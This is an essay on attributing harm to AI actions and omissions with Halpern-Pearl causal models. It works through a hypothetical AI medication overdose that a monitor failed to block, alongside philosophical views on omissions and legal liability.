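# Attributing harm to AI actions and omissions in causal models

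## The question and the tools needed to answer it

Causal attribution is the practice of saying which particular events caused a particular outcome. Lawyers and accident investigators do this as part of their work. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define it, and over the past 25 years many have used causal models, which are sets of variables with equations that describe how each variable depends on the others. They call the relation between a particular event and another that it caused "actual causation". AI systems make attribution harder because a harmful act by the system often occurs alongside someone's failure to stop it.

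Take an invented case. A hospital uses an AI system to write medication orders, and one night the system orders ten times the correct dose for a patient. A second program, the monitor, screens orders and could block this one. It lets the order through, and the patient suffers an injury. Three variables describe the night. A is 1 if the AI system orders the tenfold dose and 0 if it orders the correct one. M is 1 if the monitor blocks any tenfold order that reaches it and 0 if it lets one through. D is 1 if the patient suffers the injury and 0 if not. The equation for the injury is

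D = A × (1 − M)

and it gives four possible nights:

| Order (A) | Monitor (M) | Injury (D) | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | what happened |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | correct dose, lax monitor |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | overdose ordered and blocked |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | correct dose, nothing to block |

The injury depends on both the order and the failure to block, since the patient would be fine if either one were different. Even so, many people would name only one as the cause.

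Something close to this happened in London in 2025. As the newsletter article *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It’s Wrong?* tells it, an AI tool wrote a summary that gave a healthy man in his twenties diabetes and probable angina. A human summariser spotted problems in the draft, got distracted, and saved the uncorrected version. The false record needed both the invention and the slip, but an NHS representative called the episode "a one-off case of human error". Nor is it far-fetched for an AI system to issue drug orders. According to Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*, a pilot in Utah lets one renew prescriptions for 192 common drugs, with no human checking individual decisions after the first 250. (These are renewals. The law professor Sara Gerke warns that it would be dangerous to include drugs that need individual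 doses.)

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended the habit of picking one cause. They held that ordinary speakers divide the factors necessary for an outcome into causes and "mere conditions", and that this division is often a matter of fact, not legal policy. *Causation Outside the Law* examines their view. Their view is hard to judge without a clear statement of what depends on what, which causal models provide.

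### Causal models

The equations have a long history in the social sciences. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl trace them to Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s and use a framework that Pearl set out in 1995.

An equation in a causal model works like an assignment in a programming language, setting D to the value of the right-hand side. The dependence runs only one way. If the patient had fallen out of bed and suffered the same injury, D would be 1, but nothing would follow about what the AI system had ordered. Unlike an equation in ordinary algebra, this one can't be rearranged to solve for A. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, suggests that causation is asymmetric (if A causes B, B does not cause A) because of this asymmetry in the equations.

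Many overdoses do no damage, but the dosing equation, D = A × (1 − M), can be read as a claim about this case only. With this drug, this patient and no nurse noticing, the tenfold dose would injure the patient unless the monitor blocked it. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) takes the same approach to a forest fire, since lightning and dropped matches don't always start one. A modeller could put probabilities into the equations, which complicates the definitions, or add variables for the dryness of the wood and the supply of oxygen. The paper instead treats such conditions as built into the equation.

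A modeller also has to specify what determines A and M. Causal models contain endogenous variables, which have equations inside the model, and exogenous variables, which represent factors outside it. In the dosing case, let U₁ represent whatever led the AI system to order as it did, such as a unit conversion error, and let U₂ represent whatever led the monitor to behave as it did, such as an alarm threshold that was too high. Then A = U₁ and M = U₂. A context is an assignment of values to the exogenous variables, and the context that night was U₁ = 1, U₂ = 0. If no variable depends on itself, even indirectly through other variables, the context determines the values of all the endogenous variables. Here A = 1 and M = 0, so D = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1.

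Causal models let us calculate what would have happened otherwise. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing that variable's equation and leaving the others unchanged. If A is set to 0, M keeps its actual value of 0, so D = 0 × (1 − 0) = 0. The monitor is as lax as it actually was, but there is nothing for it to catch. If M is set to 1 instead, A keeps its actual value of 1, so D = 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. Either intervention prevents the injury.

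Halpern and Hitchcock argue that defining causation with a model that already contains causal information is not circular, because the equations record the effects of interventions, which are different from actual causation. This seems right, at least for cases like this one. An engineer could test the dosing equation on a bench by sending a tenfold order for a dummy patient, first with the block on and then off, and watching whether the pump delivers the dose. Even if she got every such result right, she would still have to work out which event caused the injury that night.

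Halpern and Hitchcock also think that once someone has chosen suitable variables, there should be an objective fact about which equations are correct. There is more freedom in choosing the variables than in choosing the equations. If a model has no variable for the nurse who connected the drip, nobody can use it to show that the nurse was a cause.

Investigators may also be unsure of the model's equations, such as whether a block would have stopped the pump, or of the context, meaning what actually happened, such as whether the tenfold order was ever sent. Halpern handles both by assigning probabilities to models and contexts, which gives a probability that the order caused the injury.

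### The but-for test

The simplest test for causation is whether the harm would have happened but for the candidate cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) defines X = x as a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and setting X to some other value x′ would have prevented the outcome. The order passes this test because setting its variable to 0 would have prevented the harm. The monitor's failure to block also passes, because setting its variable to 1 would have prevented the harm.

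The idea goes back at least to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that, with a cause and its effect, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". He did not develop the idea further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), later empiricist philosophers distrusted claims about what would have happened because these seemed to refer to unrealised possibilities that nobody could specify. David Lewis eased that distrust in 1973 by setting out when such claims are true. For example, "if the order had been correct, the patient would have been fine" is true when some possible world with a correct order and an unharmed patient is closer to the actual world than any world with a correct order and an injured patient. He then defined one event as a cause of another when a chain of such dependences links them. His 1973 theory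 was about events, so it fits the order more easily than the monitor's inaction, but he later extended it to absences, such as a gardener's failure to water the plants.

Lewis also held the past fixed, up to about the moment of the change. Suppose that both programs had read the patient's weight from the same corrupted record. Lewis excluded the inference that if the order had been correct, the record must have been sound, and so the monitor would have been working too. He called this kind of reasoning backtracking. An intervention on A also excludes it, since the intervention changes the order and leaves the record as it was.

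Lawyers also start from the but-for test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the usual view in Anglo-American law divides causation into two requirements. The first, cause in fact, is meant to be factual, and but-for is by far the dominant explicit test for it. The second, proximate cause, limits how far liability reaches, using much vaguer standards such as directness and foreseeability. The but-for test is attractive because it isolates whether the defendant made a difference or the result would have happened anyway. This matters because the law punishes people who bring about bad results more than people who merely try to.

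The but-for test does not single out one cause. A model jury instruction for discrimination cases, the Ninth Circuit's *10.3 Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment—“Because of” Defined* (2022), illustrates this with a car crash in which the defendant ran a red light and the plaintiff failed to signal a turn. Jurors are to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. Both the act and the omission pass the test, and neither has to be the sole or even the primary cause. The dosing case has the same structure, so the but-for test can't be what leads people to name only the AI system or only the monitor.

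The but-for test sometimes gives the wrong answer. If a second AI system had been ready to send the same overdose a minute later, the injury would no longer depend on the first order, although the first order would still have caused it. Halpern and Pearl developed their fuller definition of actual cause largely to handle such backups. It has had three versions, and Halpern proves that every but-for cause counts as a cause under all three, so the choice of version makes no difference in the original dosing case.

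### Dependence, causation, blame and liability

People arguing about an accident tend to treat four questions as one: what the harm depended on, what caused it, who is to blame, and who is liable.

The equations and the context determine whether an outcome depends on an action or omission. Causation usually accompanies dependence, but in the backup case there is causation without dependence, and some philosophers hold that omissions involve dependence without causation. Judging blame also requires considering what people knew. Halpern describes a doctor whose treatment kills a patient through a side effect the doctor didn't know about. The treatment caused the death, but the doctor perhaps deserves no blame, unless he should have known. The same could be true of the engineer who set the monitor's threshold, if the vendor had assured her that it would catch any overdose.

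People can also be to blame for an outcome they did not cause. In another of Halpern's examples, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets, and none of them knows which. Only the man with the live bullets causes the death. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the agent's expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent knows. Each marksman has a one in ten chance of having full responsibility and otherwise has none, so his degree of blame is 1/10.

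Ordinary people also seem to keep some of these questions apart. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave participants a story in which a human tells an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts, and it does. Participants' estimates of how likely the loss would have been without the human did not differ significantly from their estimates without the AI. But they rated the human at 82 and the AI at 62.2 on a 100-point scale of causation, and the gap was wider for blame, at 86.7 against 47.4. These are averages from an online experiment with about fifty people and a made-up story, so the exact figures matter less than the fact that the gap differs between questions.

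Liability is a legal status distinct from both blame and causation. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products, which now covers software, imposes liability without fault, so a manufacturer can owe compensation without having done anything blameworthy. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, an injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, though a court may accept proof of likelihood where full proof would be excessively difficult.

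Anglo-American law usually imposes no liability for failing to prevent a harm, even when the harm would not have happened but for the failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists exceptions for people who have a special status, who undertook the task, or who created the danger. A visitor who saw the wrong dose on the pump and kept quiet would probably not be liable. A company that sold the hospital a monitoring service might be, because it arguably undertook to catch the error.

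### Particular injuries and general claims

"This system raises error rates" is a claim about a type of event. Philosophers call this general or type causation and distinguish it from actual causation, which concerns particular events. Halpern illustrates the difference with the general claim "smoking causes lung cancer" and the particular claim that David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer last year. Evidence for one kind of claim can be poor evidence for the other.

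A surgical navigation device called TruDi shows the difference between general and actual causation. Reuters, in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found that the device drew unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in about three years on the market without AI. After its maker added a machine-learning algorithm in 2021, US regulators received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. The increase is some reason to suspect that the AI makes harm more likely in general, but not a strong one, since reports also rise when more surgeons use a device. Two patients allegedly had strokes after surgeons injured an artery, and their lawsuits say that the AI contributed. The increase settles very little about those cases. The regulator's reports aren't meant to determine causes, and the device's current owner says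 they show only that a TruDi system was in use at the time. Establishing actual causation would require knowing whether the software showed the instrument in the wrong place during each operation, and whether the surgeon would have avoided the artery if the reading had been correct.

A system's good general record doesn't show that it caused no harm in a particular case. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, imagine software that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall but misses one operable tumour, and the patient dies. Using the software was the hospital's best policy, but the family can truthfully say that the patient would probably have lived if a human had read the scan.

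### Why AI systems make the question pressing

The same problems arise without AI, and the crash at the intersection has the same form as the dosing case. AI systems make such cases common because so many parties are involved. Carro and Lagnado point to supply chains with many actors, and to harms that typically arise from a combination of human behaviour, system failures and inadequate oversight. They note that someone has to select which contributions to pursue before any question of proof comes up. Medicine has begun to divide responsibility deliberately. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the American Medical Association has assigned distinct responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and healthcare organisations.

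Many of these contributions are failures to check, warn or stop. *At A Tennessee Hospital, Nurse Stole Fentanyl And AI Missed It* (HealthDay, 2026) describes a nurse in Chattanooga who for months took fentanyl left over from surgery, at a hospital that used AI software to detect missing drugs. According to the state nursing board's order, the software overlooked missing drugs and other inconsistencies that it should have flagged. Here a person did the harm and the software failed to catch it, the reverse of what happened with the false NHS record. Hospitals do not have to report such malfunctions to anyone, so nobody knows how often they happen. The omission is hard to attribute even in this case. Terri Vidals, founder of the firm Rxpert Solutions, questioned whether user error was to blame, which would make the people running the software responsible for the failure.

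## Whether a failure to act can be a cause, and how it enters a model

In the dosing model, the monitor's failure to block the order is the value M = 0, and it passes the but-for test, just as the order does. Some philosophers still refuse to call the failure a cause. The order was an event with a time and a place, but the failure is the absence of an event, and it is hard to see how something that didn't happen could injure anyone.

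Philosophers usually discuss omissions with dead plants. In Halpern and Hitchcock's version, a homeowner goes away in hot weather, her neighbour doesn't water the flowers, and the flowers die. If H is 1 when the weather is hot, W is 1 when the neighbour waters, and D is 1 when the flowers die, then

D = H × (1 − W)

This is the dosing equation with the weather in place of the AI system's order and the neighbour in place of the monitor. Nobody in the debate disputes the equation. The disagreement is about whether the neighbour's omission caused the flowers to die, and Halpern and Hitchcock find four answers in the literature. Omissions are never causes; or they are genuine causes in cases like this one; or they have a secondary causal status; or it depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. (Halpern and Hitchcock can reproduce all four by varying which courses of events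 count as normal.)

### Too many omissions

David Lewis held that omissions are causes, and so does Jonathan Schaffer. McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, traces Lewis's view to the premise that an omission causes an event if both occurred and the event would not have occurred had the agent done the omitted thing. On this premise, if a patient was injured but would have been fine had a monitor blocked an order, the monitor's failure to block it caused the injury.

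Lewis also thought it absurd to deny that absences can be causes. A person thrown into empty space dies for lack of air and pressure, so anyone who thinks that absences cause nothing has to deny that the void is deadly. Beebee (2004) does deny this, and quotes Lewis as saying that merely stating the denial refutes it.

The trouble with Lewis's premise is that it applies to far too many omissions. Suppose that n people or programs could have blocked the overdose, and let Mᵢ be 1 if number i blocks it. Then

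D = A × (1 − M₁) × (1 − M₂) × … × (1 − Mₙ)

That night every Mᵢ was 0, so D was 1. Setting any one of them to 1 makes its factor 0, so D becomes 0 and the patient is unharmed. All n omissions therefore pass the but-for test. M₁ represents the monitor, but M₂ might represent a pharmacist busy on another ward, M₃ a virus scanner that could have dropped the message on the hospital's network, and M₄ an engineer in another country who could have logged in and stopped the pump if she had known.

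*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) describes a similar case. A patient, Billy, goes without his medicine because his assigned doctor forgets to give it to him, though any of the 99 other doctors in the hospital could have done so. The omitted events needn't involve people. In one of Beebee's examples, some orchids die of thirst, but they would have lived if a cow had got into the house and flicked a glass of water over them with its tail.

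Lewis accepted that all n omissions caused the injury, but he held that there are many reasons not to say something true, such as that it is irrelevant, misleading or already known to everyone. *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* quotes Ned Hall defending a similar move. The big bang may well be among the causes of today's snowfall, though nobody would mention it if asked what caused the snow. Hall thinks that treating this as an objection confuses an egalitarian sense of "cause" with a narrower one that gives heavy weight to salience.

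McGrath argues that rules of conversation are good at explaining why people don't mention a cause, but much worse at explaining why they believe it isn't one. In her example, Barry promises to water Alice's plant and doesn't, and the plant dies. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, didn't water it either. If asked, Alice would sincerely say that Carlos's failure to water the plant was not a cause of its death.

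Lewis's defenders could say that Alice is confused, as people may be when they deny that Caesar's birth was a cause of his death. McGrath replies that those people should change their minds once someone shows them a causal chain from the birth to the death. But telling Alice that the plant would have lived if Carlos had watered it only makes her doubt that dependence is enough for causation, so the example becomes evidence against that premise. Beebee concedes that some people, if asked directly, might count the omissions of strangers as causes, but she doubts that many would say the same about the cow.

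### Explaining without causing

Beebee avoids the problem by denying that omissions cause anything, a view the legal philosopher Michael Moore shares. She takes causation to be a relation between events, and there is no event of the monitor's not blocking the order, so the monitor's failure can't be a cause. The same reasoning rules out the pharmacist's failure. Most people would agree about the pharmacist, but they think the monitor's failure was a cause. Beebee replies that either view conflicts with common sense. Hers does so about the monitor, and Lewis's does so about the pharmacist, the virus scanner and the engineer abroad.

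Beebee accepts that citing an omission can help explain an event, because an explanation can give information about how an event came about without naming any of its causes. "Kennedy died because somebody shot him" is a true explanation, but it doesn't pick out a cause. The cause was one particular shot, and there was no further event of somebody or other shooting him. "The patient was injured because the monitor didn't block the order" is also true. It conveys that no block occurred, and that if one had, the pump would have stayed idle. On Beebee's view, the mistake comes only when someone turns this into "the monitor's failure caused the injury", so an accident investigator could accept her view and change only some verbs in the report.

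But there are as many true explanations as there were omissions. On Beebee's account, the patient was also injured because the pharmacist didn't block the order. She says this is true but a poor answer to someone who wants to know whom to blame, just as it's true but unhelpful to say that she went to a seminar because no polar bear attacked her. This is close to Lewis's reply, and McGrath's complaint seems to apply to it too, since Alice would presumably also deny that her plant died *because* Carlos didn't water it. Beebee claims only that her view does no worse than its rivals here. *Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated* argues that this sort of view needs better support than it has, and rejects arguments for it from physicalism and from the wish to posit as few kinds of thing as possible.

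### Production and dependence

Another reason to treat the order differently from the monitor's failure to block it is that only the order was physically connected to the injury. The order set off a signal, the signal drove the pump, and the pump pushed the drug into the patient's blood.

In *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, Dowe sets out the conserved quantity theory, which he shares with Wesley Salmon. On this theory, processes and interactions must link a cause to its effect, and both are defined using conserved quantities such as energy and momentum. For example, Dowe didn't throw a rock through the window across the road one morning, but on his theory this omission didn't cause the window to stay whole.

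Hall, in *2 concepts of causation*, keeps both ideas by separating two relations. One is dependence, which the but-for test looks for. The other is production, in which one event brings another about. Hall starts from five claims that all seem true but conflict:

- dependence is enough for causation
- omissions can be causes and effects
- causation is transitive (a cause of a cause of something is itself a cause of that thing)
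- a chain that is continuous in space and time links each cause to its effect
- the causal structure of a process is fixed by its own character together with the laws of nature

Part of the conflict arises because an omission has no location from which a continuous chain could start. Hall resolves the conflict by treating the claims as descriptions of two different relations, dependence and production. The claims about dependence and omissions are true of dependence, and the other three are true of production.

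In the dosing case, this distinction gives a fairly principled reason for singling out the AI system. The injury depended on both the order and the failure to block it, but only the order produced the injury. The distinction does not reduce the number of omissions that count as causes, however, because the injury depended on the pharmacist's failure in exactly the same way as on the monitor's.

*Absence and Abnormality* attributes to Schaffer the worry that banning absences from being causes makes theories of causation too restrictive. For example, suppose that in a different pump an electric current holds a clamp shut on the drug line, and a saboteur cuts the current. The clamp springs open, the drug runs in under gravity, and the patient is injured. The saboteur removed what was holding the drug back rather than pushing it in, so the link between his act and the injury runs through an absence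 of current. If production is what matters, he has the same secondary status as a monitor that fell silent, which is hard to believe. Philosophers call this pattern double prevention, because one event prevents something that would have prevented the outcome.

Perhaps we don't need to choose one theory of causation. Kistler's *Metaphysics of Causation* (2025) concludes that none of the main theories fully reduces causation to something else, but that some help distinguish several useful concepts of it.

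### What the agent was supposed to do

McGrath thinks the obvious difference between Barry and Carlos is that Barry promised to water the plant. Most philosophers assume that a promise can't affect what caused a plant to die, so they conclude that either both omissions were causes or neither was. McGrath rejects this assumption and argues that causation by omission has a normative component. In her 2005 version of the argument, an omission causes an event if the omitted act was a *normal* would-be preventer of it. A program that the hospital installed to block overdoses is a normal would-be preventer of overdoses, but a virus scanner isn't.

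"Normal" has to cover more than keeping promises. In Beebee's discussion, a geranium survives a London winter because there is no frost. People cite the missing frost as a cause, but not the missing koala that would have eaten the plant, because frost is usual in London and koalas aren't. Hart and Honoré thought people single out an omission because it departs from what is usual. The legal scholar Jane Stapleton found cases that this doesn't fit. If a man ignores his dog's eye infection and the dog goes blind, people call his neglect a cause even if he has always neglected the dog, because an owner ought to look after his pet.

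Beebee combines these suggestions into a definition on which an absence is a cause if the outcome depends on it and it either is unusual or violates some norm. She thinks this captures what ordinary speakers say about as well as anyone could wish, but she rejects it as an account of causation. Different people have different standards, so whether a drug company's failure to warn caused a side effect would depend on how much foresight each person expects of drug companies. In other cases there may be no answer. Suppose Flora does her neighbours favours, such as watering their orchids, but always stops after a month or so. It's unclear whether her stopping on day thirty is normal. A monitor that has missed every overdose for a year raises the same difficulty, because its failure departs from its specification but is typical of its record.

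*Absence and Abnormality* raises a different objection, arguing that double prevention provides counterexamples to two influential versions of the approach. The clamp suggests how such a counterexample could work. Suppose a nurse starts every infusion by cutting the current, as her training requires. The absence of current is then normal and breaks no rule, yet it is how she makes the drug flow.

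Of the four views, McGrath's seems to best describe which omissions people pick out. Its drawback is that two engineers could agree about every event that night, and about what would have happened under every intervention, but still disagree about what caused the injury because they disagree about what the monitor was for.

### What an omission is

Omissions are hard to treat as causes partly because it isn't clear what sort of thing an omission is. Bernstein, in *Omissions as Possibilities*, considers an airline technician who has a snack when he should be performing a safety check, after which the plane crashes. His omission isn't the snack, since he could have danced or read a book instead and the check would still not have happened, and the plane might well have crashed even if he hadn't had the snack. The omission isn't any particular stretch of his afternoon either, since he could have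 done the half-hour check at any time between one and three.

Henne (2019), in *Omissions, Causation, and Modality*, argues that omissions are nothing at all. His example is an author who means to thank all eleven members of her lab but lists only nine. "There was an omission of two names" seems to describe a thing that one could find in the text. Henne rephrases it as one statement about the nine names that are there and another about what should be there. Neither statement requires omissions to exist.

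Bernstein objects that if omissions are nothing, the technician's omission is no different from Barack Obama's failure to perform the safety check, because all non-existent things are alike. On Henne's version of the view, the two differ because the technician should have performed the check and Obama shouldn't have, but this answer again relies on norms.

Bernstein proposes that an omission is partly a possibility. It consists of an event that actually happened (the technician's snack), an event in another possible world (the safety check), and a similarity between them that makes the check something the technician could have been doing. Context determines which similarities count. The possible event must also occur in a world close to the actual one. Very little would have to change for the technician to perform the check. More would have to change for Obama, who would need to be at the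 airport, know that the check was due and know how to do it, and still more for Abraham Lincoln, who would also have to be alive. Bernstein calls the possible event "causally salient" rather than claiming that it causes the crash, and she thinks this status can be vague. If an aviation hobbyist who knew the procedure was standing near the plane, there may be no fact about whether he omitted to check it.

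Beebee had already considered closeness as a test for which absences are causes, and she raised two objections. The first is that any cutoff would be arbitrary. The second is that if the dog's owner is negligent enough, a world in which he takes it to the vet may be as remote as one in which a stranger does, yet people still blame the owner and not the stranger. I think the second objection is more worrying for AI systems. A monitor that needed only a slightly lower alarm threshold came closer to blocking the overdose than one so badly built that it needed a complete rewrite, so the closeness test gives less reason to count the worse monitor's failure as an omission.

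Unlike Henne, Tiehen treats omissions as real in *The Role Functionalist Theory of Absences*. He takes them to be instances of properties defined by their causal roles, much as some philosophers define pain by its typical causes and effects.

### Coding an omission

A modeller doesn't have to settle any of this, because McGrath's working definition is enough. On that definition, an omission occurs when no event of a certain type occurs during a period determined by the context. To code the monitor's omission, the modeller states the type of event and the period. For instance, M = 0 could mean that no block signal reached the pump between the arrival of the order and the start of the infusion. A block that arrives an hour after the drug has gone in also leaves M at 0, because it falls outside that period.

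The variable also specifies what the omission is compared with, because M = 0 rules out M = 1. This fits a suggestion by Botterill and Lavelle in *The Absent Relata Problem*. They find the accounts of Beebee, Dowe and Schaffer all unsatisfactory, and would start from explanations of why one thing happened rather than another, leaving scientists to investigate the processes that produced the outcome.

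The choice of which value gets 1 and which gets 0 is arbitrary. If S is 1 when the monitor stays silent and 0 when it blocks, then S = 1 − M and the equation becomes D = A × S. The omission is now coded as 1, and every intervention has the same result as before. Halpern and Hitchcock use this sort of coding for a story about an assassin who decides not to poison a cup of coffee, with a variable that is 1 when he doesn't put the poison in.

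Sometimes it isn't clear whether there was an omission to code. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath. Let G be 1 if there is gas, B be 1 if she breathes and V be 1 if she survives, so that V = 1 − G × B. With gas present, she survives only if B = 0. One could describe B = 0 as something she did, with some effort, or as the absence of breathing. The model is the same under both descriptions, but the choice matters on Beebee's view, because if B = 0 is merely an absence, it didn't cause her survival.

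### Two designs for the monitor

A product's design can create the same ambiguity. Suppose a vendor sells the dosing monitor in two designs. In the blocking design, an order goes through unless the monitor sends a block. In the approval design, an order waits until the monitor sends an approval. Both use the same screening software with an alarm threshold that is too high, so the software does not flag the tenfold order. The blocking monitor then does nothing, the approval monitor sends its approval, and the patient is injured in both cases.

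For the approval design, let P be 1 if the monitor approves the order. The equation is D = A × P, which is the blocking equation with P in place of 1 − M. The lapse is a but-for cause in both designs, but anyone who thinks that omissions are never causes must say it caused the injury in at most one of them. On that view, the vendor could change whether its product causes injuries by reversing a default setting, without making the screening better or worse. This seems like a good reason not to give much weight to the distinction between acts and omissions in this case.

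The designs aren't equivalent in every respect, though. A variable with two values can't show the difference, but one with three values can. Let the monitor send a block, send an approval or stay silent. If a tenfold order arrives, the results are:

| Monitor's output | Blocking design | Approval design |
|---|---|---|
| Block | no injury | no injury |
| Approval | injury | injury |
| Silence | injury | no injury |

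On the night in question, the approval monitor could have spared the patient by doing nothing, whereas the blocking monitor would have had to act. So the act and the omission really differ, and the equations represent the difference without requiring any view about what omissions are. The difference also matters in practice, because if the monitor crashes, the blocking design lets every overdose through, while the approval design stops every order, including those for drugs that patients urgently need.

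Production doesn't match the distinction between act and omission either. If the approval message carries the order on to the pump, a continuous process runs from the monitor to the injury. If the message only releases a software lock on an order already waiting at the pump, the monitor removed an obstacle, as the saboteur did with the clamp, so it acted without producing the injury. Whether the monitor produced the injury therefore depends on wiring that the patient and the hospital would normally have no reason to care about.

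### Choosing variables and their values

Modellers have more freedom in choosing variables than in choosing equations, but Halpern and Hitchcock think some choices of variables are mistakes because they lead to equations that get the effects of interventions wrong. Most of their advice is about avoiding such mistakes.

A variable needs enough values to express the dependences that matter. Their example is a group of soldiers who obey the highest-ranking officer when orders conflict. If each officer's only values are "orders a march" and "gives no order", the model cannot represent a conflict, so each officer needs a third value for giving some other order. The monitor needed a third value for a similar reason.

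The values of a single variable should be mutually exclusive, and the values of different variables should be logically independent. A modeller shouldn't use one variable for whether Martha says "hello" and another for whether she says "hello" loudly, since nobody could intervene to make her say it loudly without saying it. If a bug could make the monitor send both an approval and a block for the same order, it would be better to replace the three-valued monitor variable with a separate variable for each message.

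Events at different times need different variables. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a careless camper who will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May. If he goes, his campfire will start a forest fire. If C represents camping and a single variable F represents a forest fire in either month, the equations are C = 1 − F and F = C, which have no solution when each variable must be 0 or 1. Using separate variables for the May and June fires removes the contradiction.

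Variables can also carry presuppositions. If D is 1 when Jones dies just before his 80th birthday and 0 when he lives on, then D has no value if he was never born, so nobody can use it to show that his birth caused his death. Similarly, if D = 0 means that the patient leaves hospital unharmed, nobody can use D to blame the injury on her admission.

It's harder to say when a model has *enough* variables. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest adding more and checking whether the verdict changes. If it keeps switching between "cause" and "not a cause", a lawyer could fairly object to an opponent who stops adding variables at a convenient point. If it settles, that is a strong reason to accept the model at which it settled. They guess that a new variable changes the verdict only if it creates a new path of influence between the variables, rather than adding a step to an existing one, but they leave the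 exact conditions as an open problem.

None of this advice determines whether the pharmacist belongs in the dosing model. Models with and without her can both have correct equations, independent variables and a stable verdict about the monitor. Only the larger model includes her failure to block the order, which it treats as a but-for cause of the injury alongside the monitor's. The monitor's vendor would obviously prefer that model. Halpern and Hitchcock expect each side in such a dispute to justify its choice, and they say that their guidelines usually won't single out one set of variables.

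## Testing whether the harm depended on the act or the omission

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when something else would have caused the same harm anyway. Halpern and Pearl kept the test but let the analyst fix some of the other variables first. They published their definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. The 2005 and 2015 versions differ on whether a monitor's failure to send an alert counts as a cause of the harm when nobody would have acted on the alert.

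### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Let φ be the outcome, such as D = 1, and let X = x be the candidate cause, where X may be one variable or several. On the 2015 version, which Halpern calls the modified definition, X = x is an actual cause of φ in a given model and context if three conditions hold:

- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happen.
- AC2: there is a set of variables W, with actual values w, and an alternative setting x′ of X, such that [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
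- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller set of its variables satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The square brackets contain interventions, and ¬φ means that the outcome doesn't happen. So AC2 requires that if X had been x′ and the variables in W had kept their actual values, the outcome would not have happened. If W is empty, this is the but-for test. The altered course of events in AC2 is called the witness.

AC3 excludes unnecessary variables from a cause. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire. When a cause contains more than one variable, Halpern calls each one *part* of a cause. Beckers and colleagues note that the definition allows omissions to be causes, because the value x can represent not doing something.

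The 2005 version has the same AC1 and AC3. For AC2, it divides the endogenous variables into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and sets two requirements:

- AC2(a): [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, for some values x′ and w.
- AC2(b): [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for the actual values.

In AC2(a), w can be any values, including ones that W didn't actually have. That alone would count far too many things as causes, so AC2(b) also requires the outcome to occur when the candidate cause is restored to its actual value, no matter which of the changes to W are kept and which variables in Z are reset to their actual values.

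The 2005 revision added the phrase "every subset W′", which Halpern explains with an example by Hopkins and Pearl. Alan loads Ben's gun, Ben doesn't fire it, and Carl shoots the prisoner dead with his own gun. The 2001 version counted Alan's loading as a cause of the death, because the death would depend on it if Ben fired and Carl didn't. The 2005 version also requires that the prisoner still die if Carl doesn't fire and Ben, as actually happened, doesn't either. The prisoner would live in that case even though Ben's gun is loaded, so AC2(b) fails and the loading isn't a cause.

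The modified definition doesn't need AC2(b), since returning X to its actual value while W has its actual values restores what happened. Halpern says he knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one. The best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful, mostly by trying it on cases.

### A second system standing by

Suppose a second AI system would have sent the same tenfold order if the first had not. A is 1 if the first system orders the overdose, R is 1 if the second system is ready to order it, and B is 1 if the second system actually does so. No monitor would stop either order. The equations are

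B = (1 − A) × R

D = max(A, B)

That night A = 1 and R = 1, so B = (1 − 1) × 1 = 0 and D = max(1, 0) = 1. If we set A to 0, then B = (1 − 0) × 1 = 1 and D = max(0, 1) = 1. The patient suffers the injury either way, so the first order is not a but-for cause.

A = 1 is a cause of D = 1 under the modified definition. AC1 holds because A = 1 and D = 1. AC2 holds with W = {B}, because setting A to 0 while holding B at its actual value of 0 gives D = max(0, 0) = 0. AC3 holds because A is a single variable.

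The second system's readiness, R = 1, is neither a cause of the injury nor part of one. Setting R to 0 leaves A at 1, so D is 1 whatever the value of B, and holding A or B at its actual value doesn't change that. Setting both A and R to 0 does prevent the injury, but A = 1 satisfies AC2 by itself, so the pair fails AC3.

The first system's vendor might protest that the injury would have happened anyway. This is true, but it would have happened because of a second order, and the second system sent no order that night. Holding B at 0 keeps that fact in place. If the protest did clear the first system, we would have to conclude that the patient was injured by a tenfold dose that no order caused, since the only other order never existed. (Whether the first order left the patient worse off than he would otherwise have been is a separate question.)

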